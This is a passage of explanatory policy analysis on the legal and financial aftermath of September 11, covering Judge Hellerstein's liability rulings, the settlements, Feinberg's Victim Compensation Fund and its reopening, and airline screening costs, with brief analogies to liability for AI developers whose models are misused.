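By 2003, about 70 injured people and representatives of the dead had sued, along with ten businesses that had lost property. The defendants asked Judge Hellerstein to dismiss the suits before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimants' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then let them win.

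The airlines and screening companies accepted that they owed a duty of care to passengers and crew, but denied owing one to people on the ground. Their lawyer conceded that an airline is responsible if a plane it has maintained badly falls on a house. He argued that the September 11 attacks were different because terrorists had crashed the planes deliberately and because the number of claimants was potentially limitless.

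Hellerstein rejected these arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). New York judges weigh five factors when they decide whether a duty exists:

- what the parties and society reasonably expect;
- whether claims would multiply;
- whether liability would be unlimited;
- who could best protect against the risk;
- whether the duty would open up new kinds of liability.

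The judge thought that people expected airport screening to protect those on the ground as well as those on board. The claimants were numerous, but they were a known group who had suffered injury, death or property damage. The airlines and screeners controlled who boarded and what passengers carried, so they were in the best position to stop a hijacking. Courts had previously held airlines responsible to people on the ground. Congress had also ruled out unlimited liability with the cap, which made it easier for the judge to find that the airlines owed a duty.

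The defendants also argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks, because terrorists had never before flown a hijacked plane into a building. Hellerstein replied that a company need not foresee exactly how harm will happen, as long as the harm belongs to the class of dangers that the duty exists to prevent. He contrasted the attacks with a New York case in which filling-station attendants let a customer leave his engine running while he refuelled, and the car rolled backwards and hit someone. The station was not liable, because the duty to make drivers switch off their engines exists to prevent fires and explosions. Screening, however, exists to prevent hijackings, and a hijacked plane might well crash and kill people below.

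The airlines' best precedents were rulings that fertilizer manufacturers were not liable for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center or the 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City. The bombers had turned a useful product into an explosive after it left the manufacturers' hands, and the manufacturers had no control over who bought it. New York's highest court had also refused to hold gun makers responsible for how they marketed and distributed their guns, partly because a gun passed through so many people between the manufacturer and the shooter. Hellerstein distinguished these cases on the ground that the airlines controlled access to their planes and had to screen passengers because of the risk of hijacking.

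The same distinction would probably matter after an attack in which someone misused an AI model. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse customers and monitor what they do, which makes it more like an airline. If it releases the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control and looks more like a fertilizer manufacturer. Claimants would reply that the developer chose to give up control and knew people might misuse the model.

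Hellerstein also let most of the claims against Boeing proceed. Claimants from the Pentagon and Pennsylvania crashes alleged that Boeing's cockpit doors were too easy to break through. Boeing answered that federal regulators had not required impenetrable doors, that the terrorists' crimes broke the chain of causation, and that terrorists were not the doors' intended users. Hellerstein thought the intended users were the pilots and passengers who relied on the door staying shut. He wrote that, on Boeing's reasoning, no manufacturer of a door and lock could ever be liable. He dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash because Virginia does not allow such claims about products, but he let those over the Pennsylvania crash proceed. Claims against the World Trade Center's owners over fire safety and evacuation also went ahead, although the claimants later withdrew those against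 Silverstein's companies.

Hellerstein stressed that he was not deciding whether anyone had acted unreasonably or whether carelessness had caused the deaths. The ruling still alarmed other industries. A lawyers' article in MarineLink, *Court allows September 11 lawsuits to proceed*, warned shipowners that "virtually anything is now considered foreseeable" and that obeying the law might not be enough. The warning overstates the ruling, which depended heavily on the airlines' control over boarding.

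Later rulings showed how much an airline's control over passenger screening mattered. Silverstein's companies argued that American Airlines shared responsibility for the crash of United Flight 175 because it had waited 21 minutes to tell federal authorities that its own Flight 11 had been hijacked. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re September 11 Litigation* (2009), Hellerstein held that American and its screening company owed no duty to the victims of a flight whose passengers they had neither screened nor carried. A FindLaw commentator found this ironic because Hellerstein now relied on how hard it was to foresee a second hijacking, after rejecting a similar argument in 2003. Control explains the two rulings better than foreseeability does, since American could search its own passengers but not United's. Hellerstein later dismissed a claim against United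 over 7 World Trade Center, which American's plane had indirectly destroyed, for much the same reason.

### The families who went to court

About 97 percent of the victims' claims went to the Fund, according to Courthouse News. Some families sued because the Fund deducted life insurance from its awards or because the person who died had a high income, and many also wanted to be heard.

Sheila Birnbaum, a New York lawyer whom the court appointed as mediator in 2006, reported that the cases were hard to settle partly because families had never had a chance to describe their loss in court. She arranged for families to meet staff of the airlines and security companies, and called the meetings "heart-wrenching and emotionally draining". The meetings were crucial to settling at least 30 of the 95 death and injury cases, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Half-billion dollars settles 9/11 lawsuits*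 (2009).

By March 2009 all but three of the cases were over, at a total cost of about $500 million. Birnbaum thought it impossible to judge whether these families had done better than those who used the Fund. She also warned against dividing the total by the number of cases, because their circumstances differed so much.

Hellerstein had encouraged settlement by reversing the usual order of a trial. JURIST's *9/11 compensation trial to begin in September* (2007) reported that he ordered trials in six death cases to decide damages first and fault later. Damages required less evidence, and what a victim would have earned did not depend on how carefully an airline had screened its passengers. Meanwhile, the Transportation Security Administration, the new federal screening agency, was raising security concerns that slowed the collection of evidence about fault. The six cases settled before any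 court decided who was at fault.

He also had to approve the amount of each settlement, because each one used up insurance that other claimants might need. He rejected several as disproportionately large until the parties renegotiated them. Courthouse News attributed four such rejections to excessive lawyers' fees.

In *In Re September 11 Litigation*, Hellerstein (2010) counted more than 180 depositions (interviews under oath before trial) and millions of pages of documents from the lawsuits. The defendants also wanted to question FBI agents, hoping to show that the government's failures had caused the attacks and that the hijackers would have succeeded however careful the airlines had been. Hellerstein refused in 2009, citing delay and national security. He said a trial should focus on what the airlines knew, or should have known, before the attacks. The defendants could still argue that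 better screening would not have stopped the plot.

The judge would have let the jury hear some of the findings of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. He excluded a summary of what Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a former al-Qaeda leader, had told interrogators, partly because Mohammed might have said it under torture.

No jury heard any of this. The last death case, over Mark Bavis, a passenger on United Flight 175, was due to go to trial in the autumn of 2011. His mother, Mary, argued that federal aviation rules were only a minimum standard of care, and that a jury could also ask whether United had behaved reasonably under state law. Shortly before the trial, Hellerstein ruled that the federal rules set the whole standard. This gave United a better chance of defending itself by showing that it had followed the rules, though Hellerstein had not yet decided whether it had.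 Mary Bavis settled 12 days after the ruling.

### The race for the insurance money

Most of the money claimed was for property. Barry and Kwarta put the total at about $30 billion before interest. Silverstein's companies sought $13.7 billion, insurers that had paid for damage in and around the World Trade Center sought $5.5 billion, and businesses with too little insurance sought another $6 billion. The death claims came to only about $1 billion, because most families had gone to the Fund instead.

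The three groups of property claims added up to about $25 billion, roughly eight times the airlines' insurance for the two planes that hit the towers. Days after the attacks, FlightGlobal's *Class actions by families of the victims may cost American and United* put that insurance at around $1.5 billion per aircraft, or $3 billion for both. Boeing, the airports and the screening companies had their own insurance, but claimants would have had to prove a case against each of them.

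In 2008 most of the property claimants began exchanging information about their losses with the defendants. John Martin, a retired federal judge, later mediated more than two weeks of formal talks. The two sides still had not agreed when he proposed settling the claims, which by then totaled $4.4 billion, for $1.2 billion. Both sides accepted, and the claimants received about 27 cents for each dollar they had claimed. Hellerstein thought the discount fairly reflected the difficulty of proving fault and damages.

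The insurers of American Airlines agreed to pay 48 percent of the settlement, or $576 million, and the insurers of Globe, which had screened American's passengers, agreed to pay 12 percent. The insurers of United and Huntleigh split the remaining 40 percent. The settlement was secret until The New York Times persuaded Hellerstein to publish the total and each insurer's contribution. He kept the amounts paid to individual claimants confidential.

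Silverstein's companies had not joined the settlement, and they objected that it would use up insurance they might need. They argued that the cap had turned each defendant's insurance into a fund belonging to all the claimants, so nobody should be paid until the court had worked out everyone's fair share. Suppose two claimants each prove losses of $2 billion against a company with $3 billion of cover. Each would get $1.5 billion under Silverstein's approach, whereas New York's first-come, first-served rule could let the first to settle collect the full $2 billion and leave $1 billion for the other.

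Hellerstein applied New York's rule. He wrote that "a limitation of liability is not a fund," since Congress had capped what the defendants could owe without promising claimants anything. He cited a car accident in which an insurer had used up the policy settling with two of three injured people, leaving nothing for the third. He also pointed out that Silverstein's approach would have prevented anyone from settling until the last claimant had exhausted every appeal.

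Silverstein's companies suspected collusion too, because some insurers had interests on both sides. Hellerstein found no evidence of it and noted that the insurers with the largest stakes on both sides had stayed out of the talks. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in 2011.

Two other property claimants held out. Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond dealer, lost 658 employees in the north tower. It raised its claim from about $100 million to nearly $1 billion, but Hellerstein ruled that an employer cannot recover damages for the deaths of its employees. Cantor settled. The owner of a nearby building, Cedar & Washington, sued under an environmental law for the cost of removing toxic dust. It lost, partly because that law excuses harm caused solely by an act of war, and the courts held that the attacks qualified. Hellerstein said that this ruling should not affect the negligence cases.

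### The World Trade Center leaseholders

Silverstein's companies had already recovered large sums from their own insurers. Their policies on the main site paid up to about $3.5 billion for each "occurrence", and the companies spent years arguing that the two plane strikes counted as two occurrences. That argument succeeded against some insurers but not others. The companies eventually collected about $4.1 billion for the main site and another $831 million for 7 World Trade Center.

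The airlines argued that this was already more than the companies could legally recover from them. New York law compensates the owner of destroyed property for its lost market value or the cost of replacing it, whichever is less. It also subtracts insurance payments for the same loss. The companies had agreed to pay $2.805 billion for the main leases just before the attacks, and Hellerstein held that the lost value could not exceed that figure:

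$2.805 billion (maximum loss) − $4.1 billion (insurance) = less than zero

For 7 World Trade Center the figures were $737 million and $831 million, with the same result.

The companies' expert, by contrast, calculated a loss of almost $6.8 billion. He valued the main leases at $1.459 billion before the attacks and at minus $5.333 billion afterwards, because the companies had promised to rebuild. Insurance Journal's *Silverstein Denied Right to Seek $3.5 Billion From Airlines* (2013) reported that the companies' lawyer accused the airlines of dramatically understating the losses. After a five-day trial on damages alone, Hellerstein ruled for the airlines.

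The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re September 11 Litigation* (2015) upheld most of Hellerstein's reasoning. The companies could not claim the cost of rebuilding, and their insurance reduced any damages. But the court found that he had valued the leases incorrectly and should have asked what a buyer would have paid to take over the companies' rights and obligations, including the rent. The answer might be zero or less, so he had to reconsider the question.

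In April 2017 Hellerstein again valued the leases at $2.805 billion before the attacks. He thought the leases were unlikely to have had a negative value afterwards, because the companies that held them had no other assets and could have defaulted. The defendants now looked likely to win, but they would have had to win on every point and keep those wins on appeal. One loss could have led to a jury trial about fault. The defendants settled for $95.2 million, less than 1 percent of the $13.7 billion claim, and Hellerstein approved the settlement on 21 December 2017.

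Insurers paid this settlement too. The claimants received less because two of the airlines' insurers had become insolvent. Reuters reported that the settlement would otherwise have been $97 million.

### Whether the airlines needed the cap

| Claimants | Claimed | Settled for | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and injured people | about $1 billion | about $500 million | 2009 |
| Most property insurers and businesses | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 2010 |
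| World Trade Center leaseholders | $13.7 billion | $95 million | 2017 |

The argument for the cap is that claims could have exceeded the airlines' insurance. Without the cap, American and United could have faced tens of billions of dollars in claims when they were already losing money. Their lenders and Senator McCain had worried about this.

The three main settlements cost about $1.8 billion. That total excludes some smaller cases, including Cantor Fitzgerald's, but it is well below the estimated $3 billion of insurance cover on the two New York flights alone. The airlines therefore probably never reached their caps, although Huntleigh did.

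The cap still mattered, because without it claimants could have pursued the airlines' own assets and would have had less reason to accept such a large discount. The totals would also have been much higher if most families had sued instead of going to the Fund.

The cap was most useful in the first months after the attacks, when it removed the worst outcome from lenders' calculations. Ordinary law might have protected the airlines anyway, since nobody ever proved them negligent and the rules on damages were their main protection against the largest claim. But the airlines could not have known this in September 2001, and a bank deciding whether to lend to them that autumn could not wait 16 years to find out.

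Critics can also point to bankruptcy law to argue that Congress protected investors more than air travel. United and US Airways both kept flying through Chapter 11. If large judgments had forced American into Chapter 11, its claimants would have become creditors and might have received shares in the reorganised airline. Its existing shareholders would have been the most likely to lose money.

United's bankruptcy does not show whether an airline could have kept flying without the cap, because the cap had already limited the claims against United when it filed. An airline facing billions of dollars in uncapped claims might have struggled to borrow the money it needed to keep flying during a reorganisation, especially in late 2001. The cap probably made a chaotic failure less likely, but it is much harder to show that planes would have stopped flying without it.

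The cap's cost fell mainly on property insurers and Silverstein's companies, since most families could seek compensation from the Fund. The indemnity the airlines originally wanted would have shifted that cost to taxpayers, who could have ended up reimbursing insurers for risks they had charged premiums to cover.

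## The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

Congress kept most of the victims' families out of court by offering them compensation through the Fund. Over 33 months, the Fund paid about $7 billion, all from the Treasury, to the injured and the families of the dead. Congress later reopened it for people who fell ill after working or living near the crash sites.

### What claimants gave up and what they got

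Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages over the attacks, with two exceptions. Claimants could still sue people who had knowingly taken part in the plot, an exception Congress made clear in the Security Act two months later. They could also sue to collect money they were owed anyway, such as a life insurance payment.

In return, claimants had to show only that they were eligible and what they had lost. Congress set no limit on any award or on the total. According to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers said when Bush signed the law that they had no idea what the Fund would cost, and insurance experts thought claims could reach $18 billion. By March 2002 the estimate was $6 billion.

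The Fund covered only people who had been at the crash sites or on the planes, and only for death or physical injury. The Department of Justice's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002), the Fund's final rule, normally required an injured person to have seen a doctor within 24 hours, or 72 hours if the injury was not immediately obvious. Rescue workers could have longer. People could not claim for a home, job or business lost in the attacks.

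Attorney General John Ashcroft appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as Special Master to run the Fund. Feinberg worked without pay. He had 120 days to decide each claim, and nobody could appeal his award in court.

Families therefore had to choose between the Fund and a lawsuit without knowing exactly what the Fund would pay. Feinberg tried to reduce this risk. *Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, explains that a claim counted as filed only once it was substantially complete, so families could bring in their papers and ask for an estimate before they gave up the right to sue. The Fund also published tables of typical awards.

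### How the Fund calculated an award

An award for a death had three parts:

award = lost earnings + a standard sum for suffering − insurance, pensions and similar payments

The Department of Justice's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) sets out how staff worked out the lost earnings:

1. They took the victim's recent income, subtracted tax, and added the value of benefits such as health insurance.
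2. They projected the result to the end of an average working life, with yearly increases for inflation, productivity and experience.
3. They took off 3 percent for the risk of unemployment, and then what the victim would have spent on himself or herself.
4. They reduced the total to its present value, because a family that receives money now can earn interest on it.

In the second step, the Fund used men's figures for working life and pay rises for women too, because men's working lives were longer and their pay rises larger. This raised the awards for women. Even so, the families of women, who made up 24 percent of the dead, received 17 percent of the money.

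The standard sum was for non-economic loss, which includes pain, grief and the loss of someone's company. The final rule of March 2002 set it at $250,000 for each person who died, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant, up from $50,000 each in an earlier version. Some victims had spent many minutes as hostages or trapped in a burning building, while others had died within seconds, but nobody could know how long most of them had suffered. Feinberg and the department decided not to rank their suffering. They based the $250,000 on what the government already paid to the families of soldiers and public safety officers who died on duty.

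Congress required Feinberg to subtract life insurance, pensions, death benefits and government payments that resulted from the attacks. He interpreted this narrowly, so he did not subtract the victim's own retirement savings or most charitable gifts, and he generally did not subtract future benefits that a widow or widower would lose by remarrying. The deductions still reduced the awards by $2.9 billion, or 29 percent.

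Take a single person of 35 with no dependants and a salary of $25,000. An enquiry to the Department of Justice quotes the figure for this case in the Fund's tables of April 2002. If a life insurance policy had paid the victim's parents $25,000, the calculation would be:

$179,040 (lost earnings) + $250,000 (standard sum) = $429,040

$429,040 − $25,000 (life insurance) = $404,040

The lost earnings look low, since a salary of $25,000 adds up to $625,000 over 25 years even without a rise. Much of the difference is because the Fund subtracted what it assumed a single person would have spent on himself, including housing. For a victim with a spouse and two children, the standard sum would have been $550,000, and the lost earnings would have been higher too, because the Fund assumed married people spent less of their income on themselves.

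If the policy had paid $200,000 instead, the formula would have given $229,040. The parents would probably have received more, because Feinberg could consider a family's needs, and no family of a person who died received less than $250,000.

The person inquiring had followed the published steps but could not reproduce the $179,040, and asked for a worksheet. Families could look up roughly what they would get, but it was harder for them to check the amount.

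### Feinberg's discretion and the high earners

The standard calculation counted income only up to $231,000 a year, and 98 percent of Americans earned less than that. The limit mattered because many of the dead had worked in finance. Feinberg said projections above that level were too speculative and that families would rarely need more. He expected few awards above $3 million or $4 million, but insisted that this was a prediction and not a cap.

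A family that thought the standard award too low could ask for a hearing, but high earnings alone were not enough to change the award. If Feinberg agreed that the case was extraordinary, his staff estimated earnings from the victim's actual career but dropped some of the standard award's generous assumptions. They let the tax rate rise with income, subtracted more for personal spending, and treated bonuses as less certain than salary.

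Several families sued Feinberg in January 2003, arguing that he had in effect imposed a cap that Congress had not authorised. Judge Hellerstein dismissed the suit. An appeals court upheld the dismissal that September, saying that a cap in practice would have been illegal but that Feinberg had not imposed one.

He had compressed the awards a great deal, however. These averages, worked out from the totals that Feinberg and colleagues published, are for families of the dead after deductions:

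| Victim's yearly income | Families | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 180 | $1.1 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.3 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.4 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.7 million |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | 52 | $5.7 million |
| $2 million or more | 25 | $6.3 million |

A victim in the last row had earned at least 20 times as much as anyone in the second row, but the average award was only about four times as large. The families of the highest earners probably recovered a smaller share of their losses than anyone else. RAND, a research organisation that studied the whole compensation system in 2004, said nobody could settle this without data on individual awards, which were unavailable.

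Families of people with similar incomes could also receive very different amounts. Government Executive's *Valuing Lost Lives* (2003) lists awards between $280,000 and $2.7 million for victims aged 35 or under who had earned no more than $50,000. Dependants, life insurance and Feinberg's view of a family's circumstances could each explain much of such a gap. More than 300 families showed special needs, such as a disabled child the victim had cared for, and Feinberg could add the cost of replacing that care. He raised the standard sum for suffering in 75 cases, including some where the victim had lived for weeks or months after the attacks.

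Feinberg and his colleagues held 3,962 hearings, and he conducted 931 of them himself. Relatives testified under oath, but nobody cross-examined them.

He had less control over who in a family got the money, because that depended mainly on state law. Few states gave anything to a fiancée or an unmarried partner. These partners could usually share in an award only if the victim had named them in a will or supported them financially, or if the relatives agreed.

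### What the Fund paid

Families of 2,880 of the 2,973 eligible victims made successful claims, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). This is the source of the often-quoted 97 percent figure. These families received $6 billion in total. RAND found that awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged $2.08 million. Half of the families received less than $1.7 million.

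Another 2,680 people received $1.05 billion for injuries. Their average award was $393,000, but the median was $109,000, because a few people with severe injuries received much larger awards. The Fund's largest payment overall, $8.6 million, went to an injured survivor.

The Fund paid more injury claims than its staff expected. In 2003 they told Department of Justice auditors that they might pay about 300, but firefighters alone made 1,388 of the successful injury claims. About half of all the injured had asthma or another breathing problem. RAND reported that many emergency responders dropped lawsuits against New York City over such illnesses in order to apply to the Fund.

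Running the Fund cost $87 million, or 1.2 percent of what it paid out. Feinberg's law firm also donated work it valued at more than $7.2 million. A death claim took an average of 172 days to decide after the form arrived, while the last family to sue settled ten years after the attacks. RAND had not yet seen the costs when it wrote, but found it hard to imagine the courts would have been quicker or more efficient.

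Feinberg and colleagues attribute the 97 percent participation rate to the delay and uncertainty of lawsuits, the information they gave families in advance, and the chance to be heard in person. All of these probably helped, but the liability cap had also made lawsuits less attractive, so the rate is a poor measure of how satisfied families were.

### Where the rest of the money came from

The Fund was one part of a much larger flow of money. RAND counted $38.1 billion in payments to people and businesses that the attacks had harmed:

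| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $19.6 billion | 51% |
| Government | $15.8 billion | 42% |
| Charities | $2.7 billion | 7% |

Court cases had produced no compensation by then. The government's share excludes aid to airlines and the repair of public buildings and transport in New York. Adding the $4.6 billion in cash that airlines had received by July 2003 would raise that share to 48 percent and make the government the largest payer instead of insurers.

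Businesses received $23.3 billion of the total, mostly from insurance on their property and income. The seriously injured, and the families of the dead and injured, received $10.6 billion. Workers who lost jobs or wages in New York received $1.7 billion, although some also benefited from the payments to their employers.

Seriously injured civilians and the families of those killed received an average of $3.1 million from all sources. The Fund provided 69 percent of this, insurance 23 percent and charities 8 percent. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought that charities had given too much to families the Fund was already compensating, and too little to workers and small firms. Representatives of high earners, however, complained that charities had raised money for the bereaved and then spent it on others.

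### Whether the awards were fair

RAND distinguished two ideas of fairness. Under corrective justice, compensation should make up for what each person lost, so a banker's family should receive more than a waiter's. Under distributional justice, it should go to those with the greatest need or merit. Congress combined the two by having the Fund pay for lost earnings, as a court would, but subtract a family's other resources, as a welfare office might.

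This left families at both ends dissatisfied. Feinberg recalled that firefighters' widows asked why they were getting less than stockbrokers' widows when their husbands had died as heroes. The average award for a firefighter's death was $1.6 million, compared with about $2.5 million for someone in finance or insurance. Other families resented the deduction for life insurance, because a family that had paid for a policy received less from the Fund than neighbours who had spent the money on holidays.

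Some relatives thought the standard sum for suffering was too small for everyone. Families of September 11 (2002), a group of victims' relatives, cited an award of $5 million over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. RAND gives them some support, finding that the Fund paid substantially less for non-economic loss than juries awarded in air crash cases from the mid-1990s. But most such cases settle before trial, usually for less than a jury would award, and judges sometimes reduce verdicts afterwards.

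By the end, Feinberg thought that paying different amounts had been a mistake. He preferred a flat payment, which would be quicker to administer, might cause less resentment, and would spare officials from guessing what victims would have earned. He conceded that the same sum would mean much less to a banker's family than to a waiter's. RAND doubted that equal payments would have caused less anger, given how strongly the families of the highest earners had complained about the existing limits.

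A flat payment would also have changed what the Fund did for the airlines. Feinberg expected it to be modest, perhaps around the $250,000 that the government paid for a police officer's death, and thought that people who received so little should keep the right to sue. The law professor Anthony Sebok objected in *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund* (2004) that such a fund would not have protected the airlines, which was the Fund's original purpose. He is right about the trade-off. Tailored awards were expensive and divisive, but they were large enough to persuade even some rich families not to sue. A government that wanted to keep victims of an attack that misused AI from suing the frontier developer would have to pay on a similar scale, or take away their right to sue without offering much in return.

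### Money or accountability

In *Framing the Choice between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield found that the injured and the bereaved saw much more than money at stake in choosing between the fund and a lawsuit. They wanted to learn what had happened and make it public, to have those responsible held to account, and to help bring about changes that would prevent another attack. Giving up a lawsuit meant giving up their part in this, and they thought about the decision partly in terms of their duties as citizens.

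The Fund could not offer a substitute for this. Congress had barred Feinberg from considering fault, so a widow could tell him about her husband but could not make an airline explain its screening. Sebok thought the hearings still gave families something like the day in court they had lost, by letting them tell their story to an official who would respond. That answers part of Hadfield's finding, since many people did want to be heard, but the hearings did not let them get evidence from the other side.

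The families who refused the Fund and sued did not get a public verdict either, because all their cases ended without a trial. Families who took the Fund's money therefore gave up a smaller chance of accountability than it seemed in 2002, though a case might have reached a verdict if more of them had sued.

### Why these victims and not others

Congress had created no similar fund for the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing or the 1998 attacks on US embassies in Africa. Many people raised this when the Department of Justice asked for public comments on its rules for the Fund. Some objected to the Fund altogether, arguing that Osama bin Laden was to blame and that taxpayers' money should go to people in greater need, such as the homeless. Supporters called the Fund generous because the airlines might be unable to pay the full damages that a court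 could order.

Members of Congress introduced bills to compensate victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 on the same basis as victims of 11 September. The Oklahoma City and anthrax victims instead received tax relief, under a law that also covered 11 September.

Feinberg found most of the usual justifications for the Fund unconvincing. One is that it made up for the cap on lawsuits, but he pointed out that Congress could have passed the cap alone and let the courts decide whether it was constitutional. Another is that foreign terrorists had killed the victims on American soil, but the same was true of the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. He concluded that the country's reaction to the attacks, which he compared to its reaction to Pearl Harbor, justified the Fund. He saw it as a way for the nation to express grief and solidarity.

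This explains the mood in Congress better than it justifies the result, because families bereaved by the Oklahoma City bombing had lost no less. Feinberg may also have dismissed the first argument too quickly. Congress could have capped the airlines' liability without a fund, but the negotiations of September 2001 suggest that the cap would have been much harder to pass. The victims of 11 September had potential claims against companies that Congress wanted to save, which gave them bargaining power that most earlier victims lacked.

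### Whether to repeat it

Some people proposed a permanent law that would automatically create a similar fund after another attack by foreign terrorists, arguing that Congress would design it better in calm conditions. Feinberg saw the appeal and thought it was not too early to debate the alternatives, but he advised against passing such a law. He thought only the shock of an attack on the scale of 11 September could justify such a generous scheme, and that Congress should wait to see whether the country wanted one.

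His advice follows from his view that the Fund expressed a national feeling, which nobody can legislate for in advance. The advice is weaker if the aim is to compensate people reliably. Victims of a smaller attack would have to hope for sympathy, and Congress would again write the rules within days, while companies asked for protection.

### The reopening for illness

The first Fund stopped taking claims in December 2003, before many people who had worked in the ruins knew they were ill. Congress reopened it with the James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act, which became law on 2 January 2011. Zadroga was a New York police detective who had worked at the site and later died. The new Fund began work in autumn 2011 under Sheila Birnbaum, who had mediated the families' lawsuits against the airlines. *First Annual Status Report* (Birnbaum, 2012) describes its first year.

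The amended law extended the period it covered to 30 May 2002 and expanded the area to include the routes along which crews had carried away debris (September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, *49 U.S.C.A. § 40101*). Claimants again gave up the right to sue, this time over debris removal as well as the crashes. The new Fund therefore helped shield New York City's clean-up contractors from lawsuits, much as the first had shielded the airlines.

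The main difference between the two Funds was that Congress put no limit on the first one's budget but gave the second a fixed amount. The second Fund warned claimants that it might reduce their awards, depending on how many others it expected to apply, so a sick firefighter who proved a loss might not know how much of it the government would pay.

Congress extended the scheme in December 2015 for another five years. Under the rule that followed (Federal Register, 2016), the Fund would pay awards in full but limit them for later claimants. People whose claims had not been decided by then could receive no more than $250,000 for the suffering caused by cancer, or $90,000 for other illnesses. When calculating their lost earnings, the Fund would count no more than $200,000 of income per year. Congress had adopted the kind of fixed limits that Feinberg denied imposing on the first families.

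By the end of March 2017, the reopened Fund had made more than 15,500 decisions worth over $2.48 billion, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Messages from the Special Master* (2017). Some of these decisions revised earlier awards, so there were fewer people than decisions.

In 2019 Congress stopped limiting the total that the Fund, created as an emergency measure in September 2001, could pay. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a new law moved the deadline for claims from December 2020 to 1 October 2090 and provided whatever money the Fund needs to pay eligible people. Someone who falls ill in 2026 from dust breathed in 2001 can therefore still apply, and does not have to compete with other claimants for a limited budget.

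### Who would have paid without it

If Congress had passed the liability cap without the Fund, families who proved negligence could have used up the airlines' estimated $3 billion of insurance for the two planes that hit the towers, even before property owners and insurers claimed a share. The Fund calculated the losses from the deaths alone at $8.5 billion before deductions, and nearly all of those deaths were in New York or on those two planes.

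Families that failed to prove negligence would have been left with life insurance, pensions, social security and charity. RAND's figures put private insurance and charity at about $1 million for the average civilian victim, though charities and employers might have given more without the Fund. The poorest families would have had the least to fall back on, because they had less insurance and smaller pensions. The Fund's deductions for other payments were therefore only 15 percent of the calculated losses for victims who had earned under $25,000, compared with about 30 percent for most others.

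If there had also been no liability cap, careless airlines would have had to pay from their own assets until those ran out. Their shareholders, and then their lenders, would have borne losses that taxpayers bore instead.

Companies other than the airlines also gained. The property insurers and businesses that settled for $1.2 billion in 2010 might have received much less if thousands of bereaved families had been paid before them.

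## The airlines' fight over who pays for security

Before September 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening their own passengers, and they usually hired the security company that charged least. After the attacks, the federal government took over screening. The airlines and the government then argued for a decade over how much of the cost the airlines should still pay, until Congress eliminated their share in 2013.

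### Screening before the attacks

Kenneth Mead, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, described the old system in his *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2003). Screeners typically received 15 hours of training, the legal minimum, and earned about the minimum wage, often less than fast-food restaurants in the same airports paid new staff. Annual turnover reached 400 percent at worst, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) found that it was often above 100 percent at large airports.

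The airlines had never wanted to handle security. When hijackings became common around 1970, they lobbied for federal officers to guard boarding areas at federal expense, but the government refused. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Study and Report to Congress on Civil Aviation Security Responsibilities and Funding* (1998), officials had held for 25 years that security was a cost of doing business, like safe maintenance. The FAA wrote the security rules, and the airlines carried them out and paid for them.

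This gave airlines a reason to spend as little as the rules allowed. Cheap screening saved them money every day, while harm from a failure was rare and most of it could fall on other people. By 2001 nobody had hijacked or bombed an airliner inside the United States for more than ten years.

### What the airlines resisted in the 1990s

In 1996, after TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. The commission called for 31 improvements, and the airlines opposed several of them.

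One was bag matching, which keeps a suitcase off a plane unless its owner has boarded. It protects against a bomber who checks a bag and stays behind. Airlines said matching bags on domestic flights would cost too much and bring the system to a standstill. But *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* (2001), by the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that a study paid for by the FAA found matching would have delayed 14 percent of flights, by seven minutes on average, and cost between 25 and 52 cents per passenger. The FAA still rejected the Gore proposal as too expensive.

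After the attacks, the government let the airlines choose between bag matching and other precautions until airports had enough machines to scan every bag for explosives. The airlines chose bag matching, which counts against their earlier forecast, and Mead reported that bag matching did not bring the system to a halt. But fewer people were flying by then, so this was an easier test than a busy summer in the 1990s would have been.

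The Gore Commission also wanted criminal record and fingerprint checks for everyone who screened passengers or worked in secure areas. The industry objected, and the FAA settled for checks of screeners' job histories, with a criminal check only in unusual cases. Public Citizen reported that the FAA estimated this would have led to criminal checks on 63 of the 16,996 screeners hired in 1999. In October 2000 one of the country's largest security companies pleaded guilty to falsifying criminal checks and screeners' qualifications at a major airport, and paid more than $1 million.

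The delay in certifying screening companies is harder to blame on the airlines alone. Congress ordered the FAA to start certifying them in 1996. The agency published a first notice in early 1997, withdrew it in May 1998 and tried again in January 2000. It was ready to issue the final rule in the week of 10 September 2001. The FAA said it withdrew the first notice because it needed a reliable way to measure screeners' performance, and was testing software that projected images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, blamed slow rulemaking, which several FAA witnesses called the "bane" of aviation security. It traced the slowness to the agency's conflicting jobs of regulating the industry and promoting it. Congress had formally ended the second job in 1996. Public Citizen complained that even the FAA's proposed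 rule would have let airlines go on hiring the lowest bidder.

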